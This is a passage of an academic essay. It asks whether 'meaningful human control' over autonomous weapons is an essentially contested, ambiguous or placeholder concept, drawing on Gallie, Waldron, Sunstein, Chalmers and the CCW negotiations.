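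People can rank such parts differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon. Enemark discusses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition much like the one in Case B. Its design limits how long and how far it can fly, but Enemark doubts that it is under meaningful control, because it needs no link to an operator and may not be able to spare people who unexpectedly come close to the radar. Someone who ranks limits on time and area highest could accept all these facts and still conclude that the commander has enough control.

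The concept is also open. Early discussion of military AI dealt almost entirely with weapons that select their own targets. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, report that the discussion now extends to software that recommends targets to people, as in Case C, and ask whether the same requirement should apply to such software.

The fifth condition is harder to assess. Delegations put their own readings of a text on the record because they expect others to read it differently, so they know that their use is contested. But the United States objects to the word "control" itself, and a government that prefers another word is not trying to show that its own use of "control" is the best one.

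Meeting most of these conditions does little to set a term apart. In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), Waldron searched American law reviews and found more than forty ideas that someone had called essentially contested, including bankruptcy, motherhood and proportionality. The conditions that require an exemplar and a benefit from competition are harder to meet.

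### Looking for an exemplar

In Gallie's example of an essentially contested concept, the rival bowling teams all imitate one earlier team. "Meaningful human control" seems to lack a shared model of this kind. The phrase dates only from 2013, and the governments that Article 36 was criticising had no reason to accept its list of requirements as authoritative.

An older model would be a soldier who sees an enemy and decides whether to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot him, but he didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked less like a "Fascist" than like a fellow creature.

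Someone who thinks that killing requires a human decision can regard this as human control at its best, but someone who values control because it keeps attacks lawful has no special reason to admire it, since shooting the man would also have been lawful. An exemplar that only one side admires can't show that both sides are arguing about the same thing.

Gallie accepted something looser for democracy, where he thought it enough that very different movements trace their ideas to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. For meaningful human control, the equivalent might be the whole practice of officers directing force and answering for it. But that practice includes the night bombing of cities in the Second World War. People controlled those aircraft throughout, and probably neither side would choose the raids as an example of what it wants to preserve.

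Other philosophers have objected to the condition. Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie wrote as if an uncontested version of each concept were hidden behind the contested ones. If the parties agreed on the best example of control and what made it good, they would have little left to dispute.

### A shared problem instead

Waldron's article suggests a way to do without an exemplar. The article is about the American presidential election of 2000, when both sides appealed to "the rule of law" during the Florida recount. Some people thought going to court upheld the rule of law, and others thought endless lawsuits undermined it. They disagreed in the same way about leaving decisions to officials from one of the parties.

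Waldron suggests that there may never have been an exemplar of the rule of law. The people in this dispute may instead be trying to solve the same problem, which has occupied people for 2,500 years: how law can rule when human beings have to write, interpret and enforce it. Strict written rules, the separation of powers and the common law are rival answers. Some people think the problem has no solution and offer second-best arrangements. Waldron calls the rule of law a "solution-concept" because it is the concept of a solution to a problem that people aren't sure how to solve.

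A shared problem fits the weapons debate better than any exemplar does. The problem would be how people can stay in charge of force when a machine selects the target. States X, Y and Z give rival answers. Some supporters of a ban think there is no answer for such weapons and that nobody should therefore build them.

However, the fit depends on how one states the problem. The American directive of 2012 is about making weapons work as commanders intend. A campaigner may care more about preventing machines from deciding who dies, even when the machines work exactly as intended. A description broad enough to include both concerns, such as "what should people do about weapons that select targets?", also covers disputes about export licences and the price of missiles. Most of those who use the phrase "meaningful human control" seem to share a narrower problem, but states that reject the phrase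 may not.

### Does the competition improve anything?

Gallie thought continued argument about a concept was justified only if it did some good. In the game, the fast bowlers might never have become so fast without rivals whose supporters they wanted to win over. He admitted that it is usually very hard to tell whether competition has produced the best possible result, and that its drawbacks may be too great. For democracy, he wondered whether competition would just worsen conflicts that already had other causes.

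The debate about weapons has improved somewhat. Those who are satisfied with a human in the loop now have to explain how the analyst in Case C protects anybody by approving nearly every nomination within seconds. Enemark thinks the concept is useful because it excludes the view that any human involvement will do and makes people ask whether control is genuine or illusory. Those who rely on limits set in advance have to explain what happens when a bus stops next to the radar.

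But this progress is easier to find in academic work than in the negotiations, where states agreed only in November 2026 to draw up an instrument. A long dispute about this term can do more harm than one about art, because the weapons have developed quickly while the delegates argued, and people may die under a bad rule, or under none, before a better conception wins support.

Waldron sets a lower standard. A concept deserves the label if argument about its definition deepens people's sense of what is at stake, even if the participants are partisans who each think the phrase has one clear meaning. He adds that argument sometimes makes things worse, and that anyone who uses the label has to show this benefit. "Meaningful human control" probably meets this standard. There is much less evidence that competition is producing the best rule states could have had.

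### One concept, several conceptions

Waldron describes the rival views using terms from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A concept is the shared idea that people argue about, and a conception is one party's account of what that idea requires.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin describes a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind, but the instruction isn't limited to them. If a child later points out that an act the parent never considered is unfair, the parent should admit that the instruction covered it all along. The parent asked the children to follow the concept of fairness. By listing forbidden acts instead, the parent would have asked them to follow the parent's own conception of it.

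Similarly, a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" without defining it uses the concept, while a treaty that requires a person to approve each shot adopts State X's conception of it. Under the first treaty, an army has to act on its own conception, but others can still try to persuade it that its conception is mistaken.

Waldron stresses that people who hold different conceptions disagree about central cases as well as borderline ones. Some people think that if the United States isn't a democracy, nothing is. Others think it a poor example, because few people vote and the poorest have little power. Similarly, one delegate may regard the commander in Case B as a clear example of a person in control, because the commander chose the area, the time and the type of target, while another may see a clear example of a lack of control, because the commander has no idea which radar the munition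 will hit.

### What the sides disagree about

People may want human control because it makes attacks more likely to be lawful, because it leaves someone to hold responsible, or because it keeps decisions about killing with a moral agent, someone who can understand a moral choice and answer for it.

Enemark divides the debate into outcome-focused and agency-focused views. On an outcome-focused view, human control is a means to good outcomes. People have often failed to tell civilians from combatants, and fear or anger has driven many atrocities. If machines did better, states might have a duty to use them.

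People who focus on outcomes can still oppose autonomous weapons. Enemark gives the argument that machines could speed up attack and defence until nobody understood what was happening, and that there could then be more wars even though each attack was cleaner. Comparing machines to people as they now behave is also a problem, because the standard for machines would fall if soldiers' conduct became worse.

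On an agency-focused view, a machine can't make a moral decision even if it gives the right answer. A camera can detect a rifle-shaped object, but someone still has to judge who is carrying it and why. Proportionality requires comparing human lives with a military objective, and there is no common unit for measuring them. If software became better than soldiers at telling hunters from fighters, the rifle example would lose much of its force, but the claim that no moral agent made the decision would remain.

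Shany and Shereshevsky make the agency-focused case without relying on machines making mistakes. They assume that autonomous weapons obey humanitarian law at least as well as people do, and still object to them. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never require it. A soldier may hold fire, as Orwell did, out of pity, on moral grounds or on a whim. An autonomous weapon would use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target it found. In their view, the attacker would lose the freedom to refrain, and the person under attack would lose any hope of being spared.

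They therefore count control as meaningful only if a person can intervene in the actual targeting decision. The commander in Case B doesn't have control in this sense, but the analyst in Case C can still say no. On this view, that is an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and software that only advises.

The freedom to refrain is dangerous because a soldier who can spare an enemy for no reason can also shoot a prisoner in revenge. Only the killing is illegal, but replacing the soldier with a machine removes the opportunity for both. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that other considerations could override their argument if machines dramatically reduced suffering, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers built a weapon that sometimes held its fire as people do.

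An invented example shows that agreement on the facts would not end this dispute. Suppose a general must choose between autonomous weapons and human crews for a campaign, and everybody accepts the forecasts. With autonomous weapons, 40 civilians and 300 enemy soldiers will die. With human crews, 50 civilians and 250 enemy soldiers will die, because they make more mistakes but sometimes hold their fire. Somebody who wants the fewest civilian deaths will choose the autonomous weapons, and somebody who wants the fewest deaths overall will choose the crews. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument also favours the crews, though not because of the lower total.

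A person concerned with responsibility would ask whom a court could convict if any of the civilian deaths were unlawful. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not have foreseen a machine's strange mistake may have had neither. The state could pay compensation, but nobody would be guilty. Enemark adds that the blame has to be fair, so an army can't solve the problem by naming a scapegoat in advance.

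### A precise scheme and the values in it

In 2021, Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, published a detailed model that tries to serve all three purposes. It gives people three roles:

- As a "fail-safe actor", a person stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an "accountability attractor", a person has the kind of control that makes criminal responsibility possible if the attack breaks the law.
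- As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent.

The model then uses five levels of control, slightly modified from a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
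| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the goals beforehand, then has no further part |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's "bridge rules" connect particular weapons to these levels. Each has an "if" part, which describes the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works, and a "then" part, which states the level of control required. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, then people must supervise it at level 4.

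Every weapon needs level 1 or 2 unless states have agreed on an exception, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a few. Level 4 might be acceptable only for defence against objects. Level 3 might be enough if people chose the targets during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, where a person can still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. Long searches, learning and swarming are reasons to return to level 1 or 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

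The missile defence in Case A could pass at level 4 if the officer's power to switch it off counts as a power to override it. The munition in Case B fails because it operates at level 5 without tight limits on area and time.

If the software in Case C counts as part of a weapon system, the analyst works at level 3, approving or rejecting one nomination at a time. Nobody chose these targets during planning, so the exception for planned attacks doesn't apply and the case fails. If the screen instead showed five possible targets and required the analyst to choose one, the case would move to level 2 and could pass, even if the analyst chose just as quickly. Amoroso and Tamburrini add further requirements to try to prevent such empty compliance. Weapons must provide operators with understandable information and reasons for their suggestions, and training must make operators aware of what the machine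 gets wrong.

People with opposite values could agree about most of this. An engineer can usually say which level a weapon operates at, and an officer can say whether its mission is defensive. Filling in the "then" part of a bridge rule requires a value judgement, because even a complete description of a missile-defence system doesn't show that level 4 is enough for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer by asking whether people can still perform all three roles. This means they have decided that all three roles matter and that success in one can't make up for failure in another. Someone who cared only about outcomes would keep only the fail-safe role and might allow a very reliable weapon to operate at level 5.

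The default rule also depends on a judgement. A treaty could use the same five levels and the same descriptions of weapons, but permit every level unless states had agreed to forbid it. That treaty would be just as precise, and it would permit Case B.

Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the stricter default as prudent. Nobody can reliably predict what these weapons will do in crowded and changing surroundings, and learning systems make errors a person would easily avoid, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. States should therefore take every reasonable precaution against unlawful killing, gaps in responsibility and affronts to human dignity. A strict default also prevents a government from exploiting cases the treaty doesn't mention. Since states can negotiate exceptions, the scheme might still reassure those that fear losing their missile defences.

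This is a good argument for anyone who thinks that wrongly permitting a weapon is worse than wrongly forbidding one. But if a weapon at level 4 would kill fewer civilians than one at level 2, the strict default could lead to more deaths until states agreed on an exception, and a single government could block agreement under a consensus rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini openly give duties more weight than forecasts of overall harm when they decide what control requires, and an outcome-focused critic would reject that weighting.

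### Does the label explain anything?

Some critics think that calling a concept essentially contested adds nothing to the observation that people disagree about it. The political theorist Barry Clarke argued in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (1979) that the notion is mistaken. Calling a concept "contested" means that its users disagree about it, and adding "essentially" doesn't show that the concept itself causes the disagreement. Clarke thought that if the concept were called "contestable" instead, any eccentric use of it would be as valid as any other.

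Clarke was responding to an exchange about the concept of power. K. I. Macdonald had distinguished disputes that arise within a concept from disputes about the values the concept depends on, and had put disputes about power in the second group. Disputes about "meaningful human control" may belong there too. In the example of the general's campaign, everyone could agree about who controls what and still disagree about which deaths matter most. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* takes a middle position on democracy: it keeps Gallie's label but traces the disputes to political practice.

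Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, replies that "essentially" means more than "very". In Waldron's earlier article, it means that the disagreement is about the core of the concept. Some uses of a contested concept are still wrong. It is false that a democracy is a living animal, and it would be equally false to say that an army has meaningful control over a weapon that thieves have taken without its knowledge.

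In a 2006 review of the debate, the political scientist David Collier and his colleagues treat Gallie's seven conditions as a framework to be judged by its usefulness, so a concept need not meet all of them. For people drafting a treaty, it makes little difference whether the dispute is part of the concept or comes from the values behind it, because a dictionary won't settle it either way.

Another worry is that the label ends argument. Waldron warns that lazy theorists could use it as a "cop-out" to avoid answering criticism. Gallie feared that people who learned they could never convert their opponents might decide to get rid of them instead.

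Gallie replied that an argument can have real force without persuading everyone. A brilliant performance by the fast bowlers might convert a wavering supporter of another team, and make that team's loyal supporters demand better play from their own side. Likewise, a delegate who thought it enough for a person to approve each attack might hear about Case C and start to insist on time for reflection. The delegate would have changed position for a good reason, even though State Z was not persuaded.

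Collier and colleagues also discuss ways of settling a meaning temporarily, which the philosopher Norman Care called "practical closure". Institutions need this because they have to act while the argument continues. For example, a court can apply one definition of democracy to an election without claiming to have ended the debate about democracy.

A more cynical explanation is that states are bargaining over weapons they own or want, not arguing about values. Enemark's evidence gives this some support. The British government's definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon would meet that standard for a long time, so the Ministry of Defence could easily say that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and planned none. *Essential Contestants, Essential Contests* (2017), a work on democracy, calls Gallie's account inadequate and recommends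 studying the people who take part in such contests. In Geneva, that would mean finding out which weapons each government makes, buys and fears.

Gallie accepted that some endless disputes are just conflicts of interest. But scholars who have no weapons to protect also disagree about whether outcomes or agency matter more, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation. A government that wants support from others also has to offer reasons that don't mention its own arsenal, and those others can hold it to its reasons later. Even so, the label "essentially contested" fits the public and academic debate better than it fits some moves in the negotiations.

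### Choosing a conception

If states adopted level 1 or 2 as the definition of meaningful human control, they would overrule State Z rather than clarify what it had meant all along. Unlike a time limit that settles borderline cases, such a definition would adopt one side's conception and apply it to cases that the other side thought were clear.

This can still be worth doing. If a mother's will says "equal shares", the lawyer can divide the estate even if the daughter who nursed her thinks the result unfair. But a will takes effect without the daughters' consent, whereas a treaty binds only states that agree to it, so states whose conception was rejected may stay out.

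Waldron argued in a 2005 article that exact definitions of some value terms, such as "torture", are undesirable in themselves. American government lawyers had tried to identify the degree of pain at which harsh interrogation becomes torture. Waldron replied that interrogators have no legitimate interest in knowing exactly how much pain they may inflict. A driver can reasonably ask for a precise speed limit, but a husband can't reasonably ask how much he may frighten his wife before it counts as abuse. A precise threshold would encourage people to go right up to it.

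An army that asks for the minimum number of seconds an analyst must spend on each target nomination may be looking for the least it can do and still call the approval a decision. If the answer is ten seconds, the army may plan for analysts to spend ten seconds on each one.

The reply is that people who must obey a rule need notice of what it requires. Waldron describes several versions of this idea in his article on Florida. Lon Fuller held that laws should be public, intelligible, possible to obey and made in advance. Joseph Raz thought the basic idea of the rule of law is that law should be able to guide people. Jeremy Bentham compared judge-made law to training a dog by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. A commander who learned only at trial what "meaningful" required would have the same complaint.

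In *The Concept and the Rule of Law*, Waldron (2008) objects to reducing the rule of law to rules alone, and emphasises legal argument and the institutions that support it. Legal argument can help an officer in court, but it doesn't tell the officer what to do on the bridge of a ship. The comparison with torture is also imperfect, because soldiers may lawfully attack an enemy, while torture is never lawful. The officer in Case A has to decide whether to switch on the missile defence, and hesitation could kill the crew, so this officer is more like the driver than the interrogator.

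Governments have a weaker claim than individual officers to be told exactly what the law requires. They have legal departments, they choose which weapons to buy, and they can consult other governments first. A treaty could therefore require each state to give its officers precise instructions, and make officers punishable only for breaking them, while the state remained bound by the general duty of meaningful human control. A government whose officers had followed every instruction might still have to explain to other governments why those instructions amounted to meaningful human control.

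## A phrase left unfinished on purpose

A government that has to show its instructions amount to meaningful human control needs some idea of what the phrase requires. The phrase may be a placeholder for a requirement nobody has decided on yet. If friends write "dinner somewhere nice" in their diaries and later disagree about whether a pizzeria counts, studying the entry won't help them, because they haven't chosen a restaurant.

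### What Roff and Moyes left open

Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 that "meaningful" mainly signalled a need for collective definition. They said leaving the particulars open would "foster conversation and agreement", and they listed questions for the negotiators. Must people control the technology itself, or the wider situation in which an army uses it? How far can engineers program human control into a machine? How much should existing military practice shape the standard? Is there a fundamental threshold at all? They expected many of the answers to be political, with governments preferring the wording that suited their interests.

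The question about programming matters to Crootof's State Z, which thinks the original programming gives people enough control. Roff and Moyes's two premises did not rule out this view, so a delegate from State Z could accept the phrase in good faith and argue for the view later.

Roff and Moyes did offer some working tools for filling the gap. Their paper proposes that people control a technology better if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if its user has accurate information, if somebody takes timely action and can intervene in time, and if people are accountable "to a certain standard". Some of these conditions are also incomplete, since "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and somebody still has to set the standard of accountability.

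The international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini, whose five levels of control would forbid Case B, had earlier called the requirement "little more than an empty box" in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). They still thought the phrase had been useful, because it was easy to understand and let delegates stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins and ask instead how much control each weapon needs. But when the experts' group accepted in August 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, it did not settle what those humans would have to do.

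Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that earlier attempts to define meaningful human control had failed because they applied one formula to every weapon. The Dutch government's advisers had said that humans exercise control when they plan an attack. That works for a target that planners have already found and mapped, but a loitering munition looks for targets after launch, when the conditions that justified the launch may have changed. A formula strict enough for that munition would also restrict defences against incoming rockets, for little benefit. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* therefore proposed a strict default with agreed exceptions.

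They derived this content from ethical and legal arguments. Even if a good argument can show what states ought to mean by the term, it doesn't follow that any state has agreed to that meaning.

### Why governments sign unclear texts

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for unclear wording that allows an agreement clear wording would prevent. A vague or very general phrase can have the same effect, even if it isn't ambiguous in the linguists' sense.

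A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that two governments want opposite readings of a clause. Each values its own reading at 10, the other's reading at −4, and no agreement at 0. Neither will sign a text that clearly adopts the other's reading. If the text is open, a government that thinks its own reading will prevail with probability p expects

10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This is positive if p is more than about 29 percent. If both governments think they have an even chance, each expects to gain 3, so both sign. Neither has to be deceived. If each thinks its chance is 80 percent, they will sign even more eagerly, but at least one of them is too optimistic.

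Governments can also gain from reaching an agreement, whichever reading of it prevails. They can tell voters that they have achieved something, hold each other to the clear parts of the text, and set up a process for settling the rest. Later negotiators, a court or the people who carry out the agreement then have to supply the missing content.

### "From territories occupied"

A famous example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 (1967). In the war of June 1967, Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, the Old City of Jerusalem, and Syrian land on the Golan Heights. That November, the Council unanimously adopted a British draft of peace terms. It called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and for an end to the state of war, with every state living in peace "within secure and recognized boundaries". The English wording doesn't specify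 whether Israel must leave all the territories or only some of them.

The French text is more definite. According to *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five*, it calls for withdrawal "des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit". *Des* combines the French words for "from" and "the". A drafter who wanted to leave out "the" would have written *de territoires*.

The record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967) shows that delegates read the same words differently. India's delegate said that the draft covered "all the territories" and that India would vote on that understanding. The Soviet delegate voted for the draft as India had interpreted it. France's delegate pointed out that the French text was equally authentic and, in his view, left no room for ambiguity. Argentina's delegate would have preferred an explicit "all the territories".

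Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that the negotiators had discussed such specifications at length and deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing anyone's negotiating position. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, had told the Council before the vote that every delegation could have its own interpretation but only the resolution would bind them. He warned that adding or removing anything would destroy the balance.

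Those who wanted a complete withdrawal got the principle of withdrawal and a declaration that countries may not acquire territory by war. Israel got a link between withdrawal and peace, and the resolution did not explicitly require it to give up everything it had captured. The Council deferred the question of how far Israel had to withdraw. It asked for a special representative to "promote agreement", so the governments in the region would have to settle most of the question themselves.

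Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, and Israel withdrew from all of Sinai, which settled part of the question. The argument over other territories went on. Forty years after the vote, Lynk's *Conceived in Law* described a debate over whether the clause required complete withdrawal, allowed minor changes to the borders or let Israel keep some of the land. Lynk thinks international law settles the matter. Those who think the clause requires less than complete withdrawal can point out that the Council voted on the English version, as Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes, and that Caradon and others later described the missing "the" as deliberate, according to Palquest.

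An open text can favour the side that can more easily wait. Syria's delegate, who had no vote, complained that the clause set no time limit, and cited press reports that Israelis were already founding settlements on the captured land. Likewise, in the Geneva talks, a government that already owns an autonomous weapon can wait more comfortably than one that fears it.

Translation could also cause trouble in the CCW, because its texts in six languages are equally authentic. The French word *contrôle* often means checking or inspection, as at a passport desk, while *maîtrise* suggests mastery. A translator choosing between them might settle a question the delegates had left open in English.

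### Shared words and shared results

In 1967 the Council agreed on words without agreeing on what Israel had to do. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls both "incompletely theorized agreements". He wanted to explain how people with opposed values manage to share a legal system.

People can agree on a principle such as racial equality and still disagree about affirmative action. They can also agree on a result for different reasons. Two people may support the same law to protect endangered species, one because she cares about nature for its own sake and the other because he hopes that a rare plant will yield a medicine. People can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that it applies to a particular driver, without having any theory of punishment.

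The difference matters most to the person who has to obey. Jones knows how fast to drive, but a factory owner who has to keep pollution to a "reasonable" level must wait for somebody to say what that level is. Sunstein notes that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "reasonable" and "feasible" and leaving the details to others.

"Meaningful human control" is an agreement on words, because States X and Z could both sign it and still disagree about the munition in Case B. An agreement on results, by contrast, might permit the missile defence in Case A. One delegate could accept the system because it saves sailors' lives, another because it destroys objects and doesn't choose which people to kill, and a third because their navy relies on it. They would not have to settle whose reason was best. Similarly, governments that reject Amoroso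 and Tamburrini's ethics could accept some of their exceptions for other reasons.

Agreements on results give less guidance about new cases. If the navy extended its missile defence to crewed aircraft, the first delegate might still approve, but the second would probably object. Someone would then have to reopen the discussion that the agreement had avoided.

Sunstein thinks courts usually do better to agree on results, but argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) that agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" are crucial to making a constitution. That is a fair defence of starting the Geneva talks with an abstract phrase. The comparison is weaker for what comes afterwards, because courts normally work out what a constitution's phrases require, and the CCW has no court or agency of its own to do this.

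### Five accounts of control

A 2023 study of the debate in the experts' group examined how participants used the idea of human control while its content remained open. It covered official statements, working papers and other written contributions by 34 states and organisations from 2017 to 2022, along with observations from the meetings in 2021 and 2022. It first grouped the participants by their positions and the accounts of control they used most, then applied critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes certain policies seem natural or unthinkable. It found five accounts of control.

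| Participants | Account of human control |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Good technology carries out what commanders intend |
| Russia, Israel, India | People are always in charge, so no new rule is necessary |
| Stop Killer Robots, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of ten states from the Global South | Control is a moral duty that protects human dignity |
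| Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | People must make the decisions about force |
| Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and, to some degree, China | Control ensures that weapons comply with the law |

The states in the first two rows wrote of "supervision", "involvement" or "judgement", and never used "meaningful human control" as their own concept. The other participants had mostly stopped using "meaningful" because what it required was too contentious to agree on.

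According to the study, this openness helps states negotiate but could leave human control without any meaning and make autonomous weapons look more acceptable. In 2018, Israel told the group that humans always decide, since they decide to use the weapons. If so, every weapon is already under human control, and the phrase permits the practices that its promoters wanted to limit. The study adds that a debate confined to how weapons select and engage targets can make other military uses of AI seem harmless. The software in Case C could seem harmless for this reason.

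The evidence shows how governments argue, but not that any army bought a weapon because the phrase was open or that states would have accepted a stricter one. The danger is still plausible, because what armies do can shape the meaning of a phrase that diplomats leave open. An article published by E-International Relations argues that remote warfare has already set precedents for giving up meaningful human control, and that such practices gradually change what people consider appropriate. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties' later practice can help determine what a treaty means if it shows that they agree on its meaning. A treaty that left "meaningful" open might therefore come to require only what most armies already do.

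### Kwik's attempt to fill the gap

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022), a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam tried to fill the gap with what other people had already proposed. Kwik collected claims about what contributes to meaningful human control from official statements, reports and academic work published between 2013 and 2021. After giving every source equal weight, Kwik sorted the claims into five elements:

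- Awareness: the person who decides to deploy the weapon understands the weapon, its surroundings and how each will affect the other.
- Weaponeering: this person decides whether the weapon suits the task, and can refuse to use it.
- Context control: this person limits the weapon's tasks, targets, area or time, or arranges for someone to supervise it over a live link.
- Predictability: this person can foresee the likely effects.
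- Accountability: this person can fairly answer for the outcome.

Kwik mainly adds an order, in which awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on it. Awareness and limits together make the effects predictable, and all of these make it fair to hold someone responsible. In Case B, the commander would first find out which signals the munition accepts and what stands near the radars. A commander who understood little about the software could compensate by setting a smaller area or a shorter time. A commander who launched the munition knowing that it didn't suit the area could not use the machine's choice of target as a defence.

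Kwik's method relies on common ground, but sources disagreed about the live link, meaning a person's participation in decisions in real time. Some treated it as necessary, some rejected it as a legal requirement, and others left the question open. Kwik kept the link in the framework but noted the disagreement. State Y, which requires an operator who can veto the weapon's actions, would insist on the link, and State Z would reject it. The framework therefore clarifies the phrase best where there was least disagreement.

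Even the agreement on the other elements may be weaker than it looks, because a source that doesn't mention an element may have overlooked it or may not want it in a treaty. Giving each source equal weight suits a survey of opinions better than it suits the talks in Geneva, where a single government can block a text that all the others support.

### Filled or dropped

If the phrase is a placeholder, we would expect the negotiators to either fill it or drop it during the talks. Kwik concluded in 2022 that the international community had never managed to fill the gaps Article 36 left. The negotiators came closer to dropping it, since most participants had stopped using "meaningful" by then and the experts' group later replaced the phrase in its draft.

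This is only weak support for the diagnosis. Delegates might equally drop a phrase because it is too ambiguous or because they disagree too deeply about the values behind it. A long delay would not have refuted the diagnosis either, because part of the gap in Resolution 242 stayed open for decades.

Kwik offers better evidence by pointing out that the five elements would remain useful if states abandoned the phrase. We would expect this of a placeholder, just as the friends can delete "somewhere nice" from their diaries once they have booked a table.

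The diagnosis also depends on what people intended. It fits Roff and Moyes's use of "meaningful" well, because they said the definition was still to come. It fits "human control" less well, because they had already said that some kinds of involvement were not enough, and Article 36 had attached requirements to the phrase in 2013. It hardly applies to the governments in the first two rows of the table, which never adopted the phrase and so never agreed to help complete it.

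### The price of an exact text

A placeholder more obviously needs to be specified than a standard such as "reasonable care", because people who adopt a placeholder expect to replace it with something more definite.

But the gap may be why everyone signed. Once delegates write one reading into the text, the government that wanted the other is certain to lose 4 instead of having an even chance of gaining 10, and would do better with no agreement. It may resist even earlier, as soon as a new draft lowers its chance of the gain below 29 percent. This helps explain why delegates fight over small wording changes. Under a consensus rule, one government in this position can block the text.

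The losing government may stay if the treaty offers enough in return. If it values the other provisions at 5, it still gains 1 by signing. Those provisions might include exceptions for its missile defences or limits on weapons that its rivals are building. Drafters can also fill the gap in stages. They can start with weapons on which governments already agree and set a date for deciding whether a live link is necessary. That date may pass with the hardest question still open, as it was in Kwik's framework.

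The governments that want a live link could instead adopt an exact text without the others, but State Z would then probably stay out. How much those governments would lose depends on what State Z would have done under the open phrase. If it would have kept launching the munition in Case B and called the programming "meaningful human control", they would lose its signature but no actual restraint.

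## Tests that tell the kinds apart

Governments should find out whether exact wording would end their dispute before they risk losing State Z's signature by insisting on it. They can rarely tell from the complaint that the term is "too vague", because people say that about every kind of unclarity.

### Four questions to ask

Suppose two people disagree about whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. A mediator could put four questions to them:

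1. Do they differ only over a point on a scale they share? If they rank weapons in the same order, from most control to least, and only draw the line in different places, the problem is vagueness.
2. Does the dispute end when the mediator bans the word "control" and each side has to say what it means? If so, the problem is ambiguity.
3. Did the case arise only after somebody fixed the wording? If the two sides agreed about every earlier weapon, and this one has a feature the drafters never considered, the problem is open texture.
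4. Do they still differ over what the law ought to require, and give reasons of value? If so, the term is contested.

For the loitering munition in Case B, most people would rank a one-minute search as leaving the commander more control than a two-hour search, and a two-hour search more than a thirty-day one. A delegate from State X may refuse to rank the three because nobody approves the target in any of them. That delegate doesn't measure control by search time, so changing the time limit won't resolve the disagreement.

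The fact that a weapon is recent is not enough to show open texture. The swarm passes this test, but a munition that differs from its predecessors only in flying longer does not.

None of the four questions detects a placeholder, because whether a phrase is one depends on what people intended when they adopted it. The mediator would have to look at the record of the negotiations to find out.

### Banning the word

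The ban on "control" comes from a general method for arguments that the philosopher David Chalmers recommends in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He begins with a story told by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about what the man and the squirrel did, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

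Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To find out, he uses what he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it almost certainly was.

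One test is to ban the disputed word and see whether people can still state their disagreement. People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer usually can, for instance by disagreeing about whether he used the knife. This is much harder for people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, because they already agree about its size and orbit. The ban should also cover near-synonyms, since a delegate who replaces "control" with "mastery" has not explained anything.

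When two people define a word differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own number. One philosopher may say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. These become freedom₁ and freedom₂. If the two philosophers agree that freedom₁ brings a limited kind of moral responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if anybody had it, they have nothing left to argue about. But if one of them thinks that nobody is responsible for anything without freedom₂, they really disagree about what moral responsibility requires.

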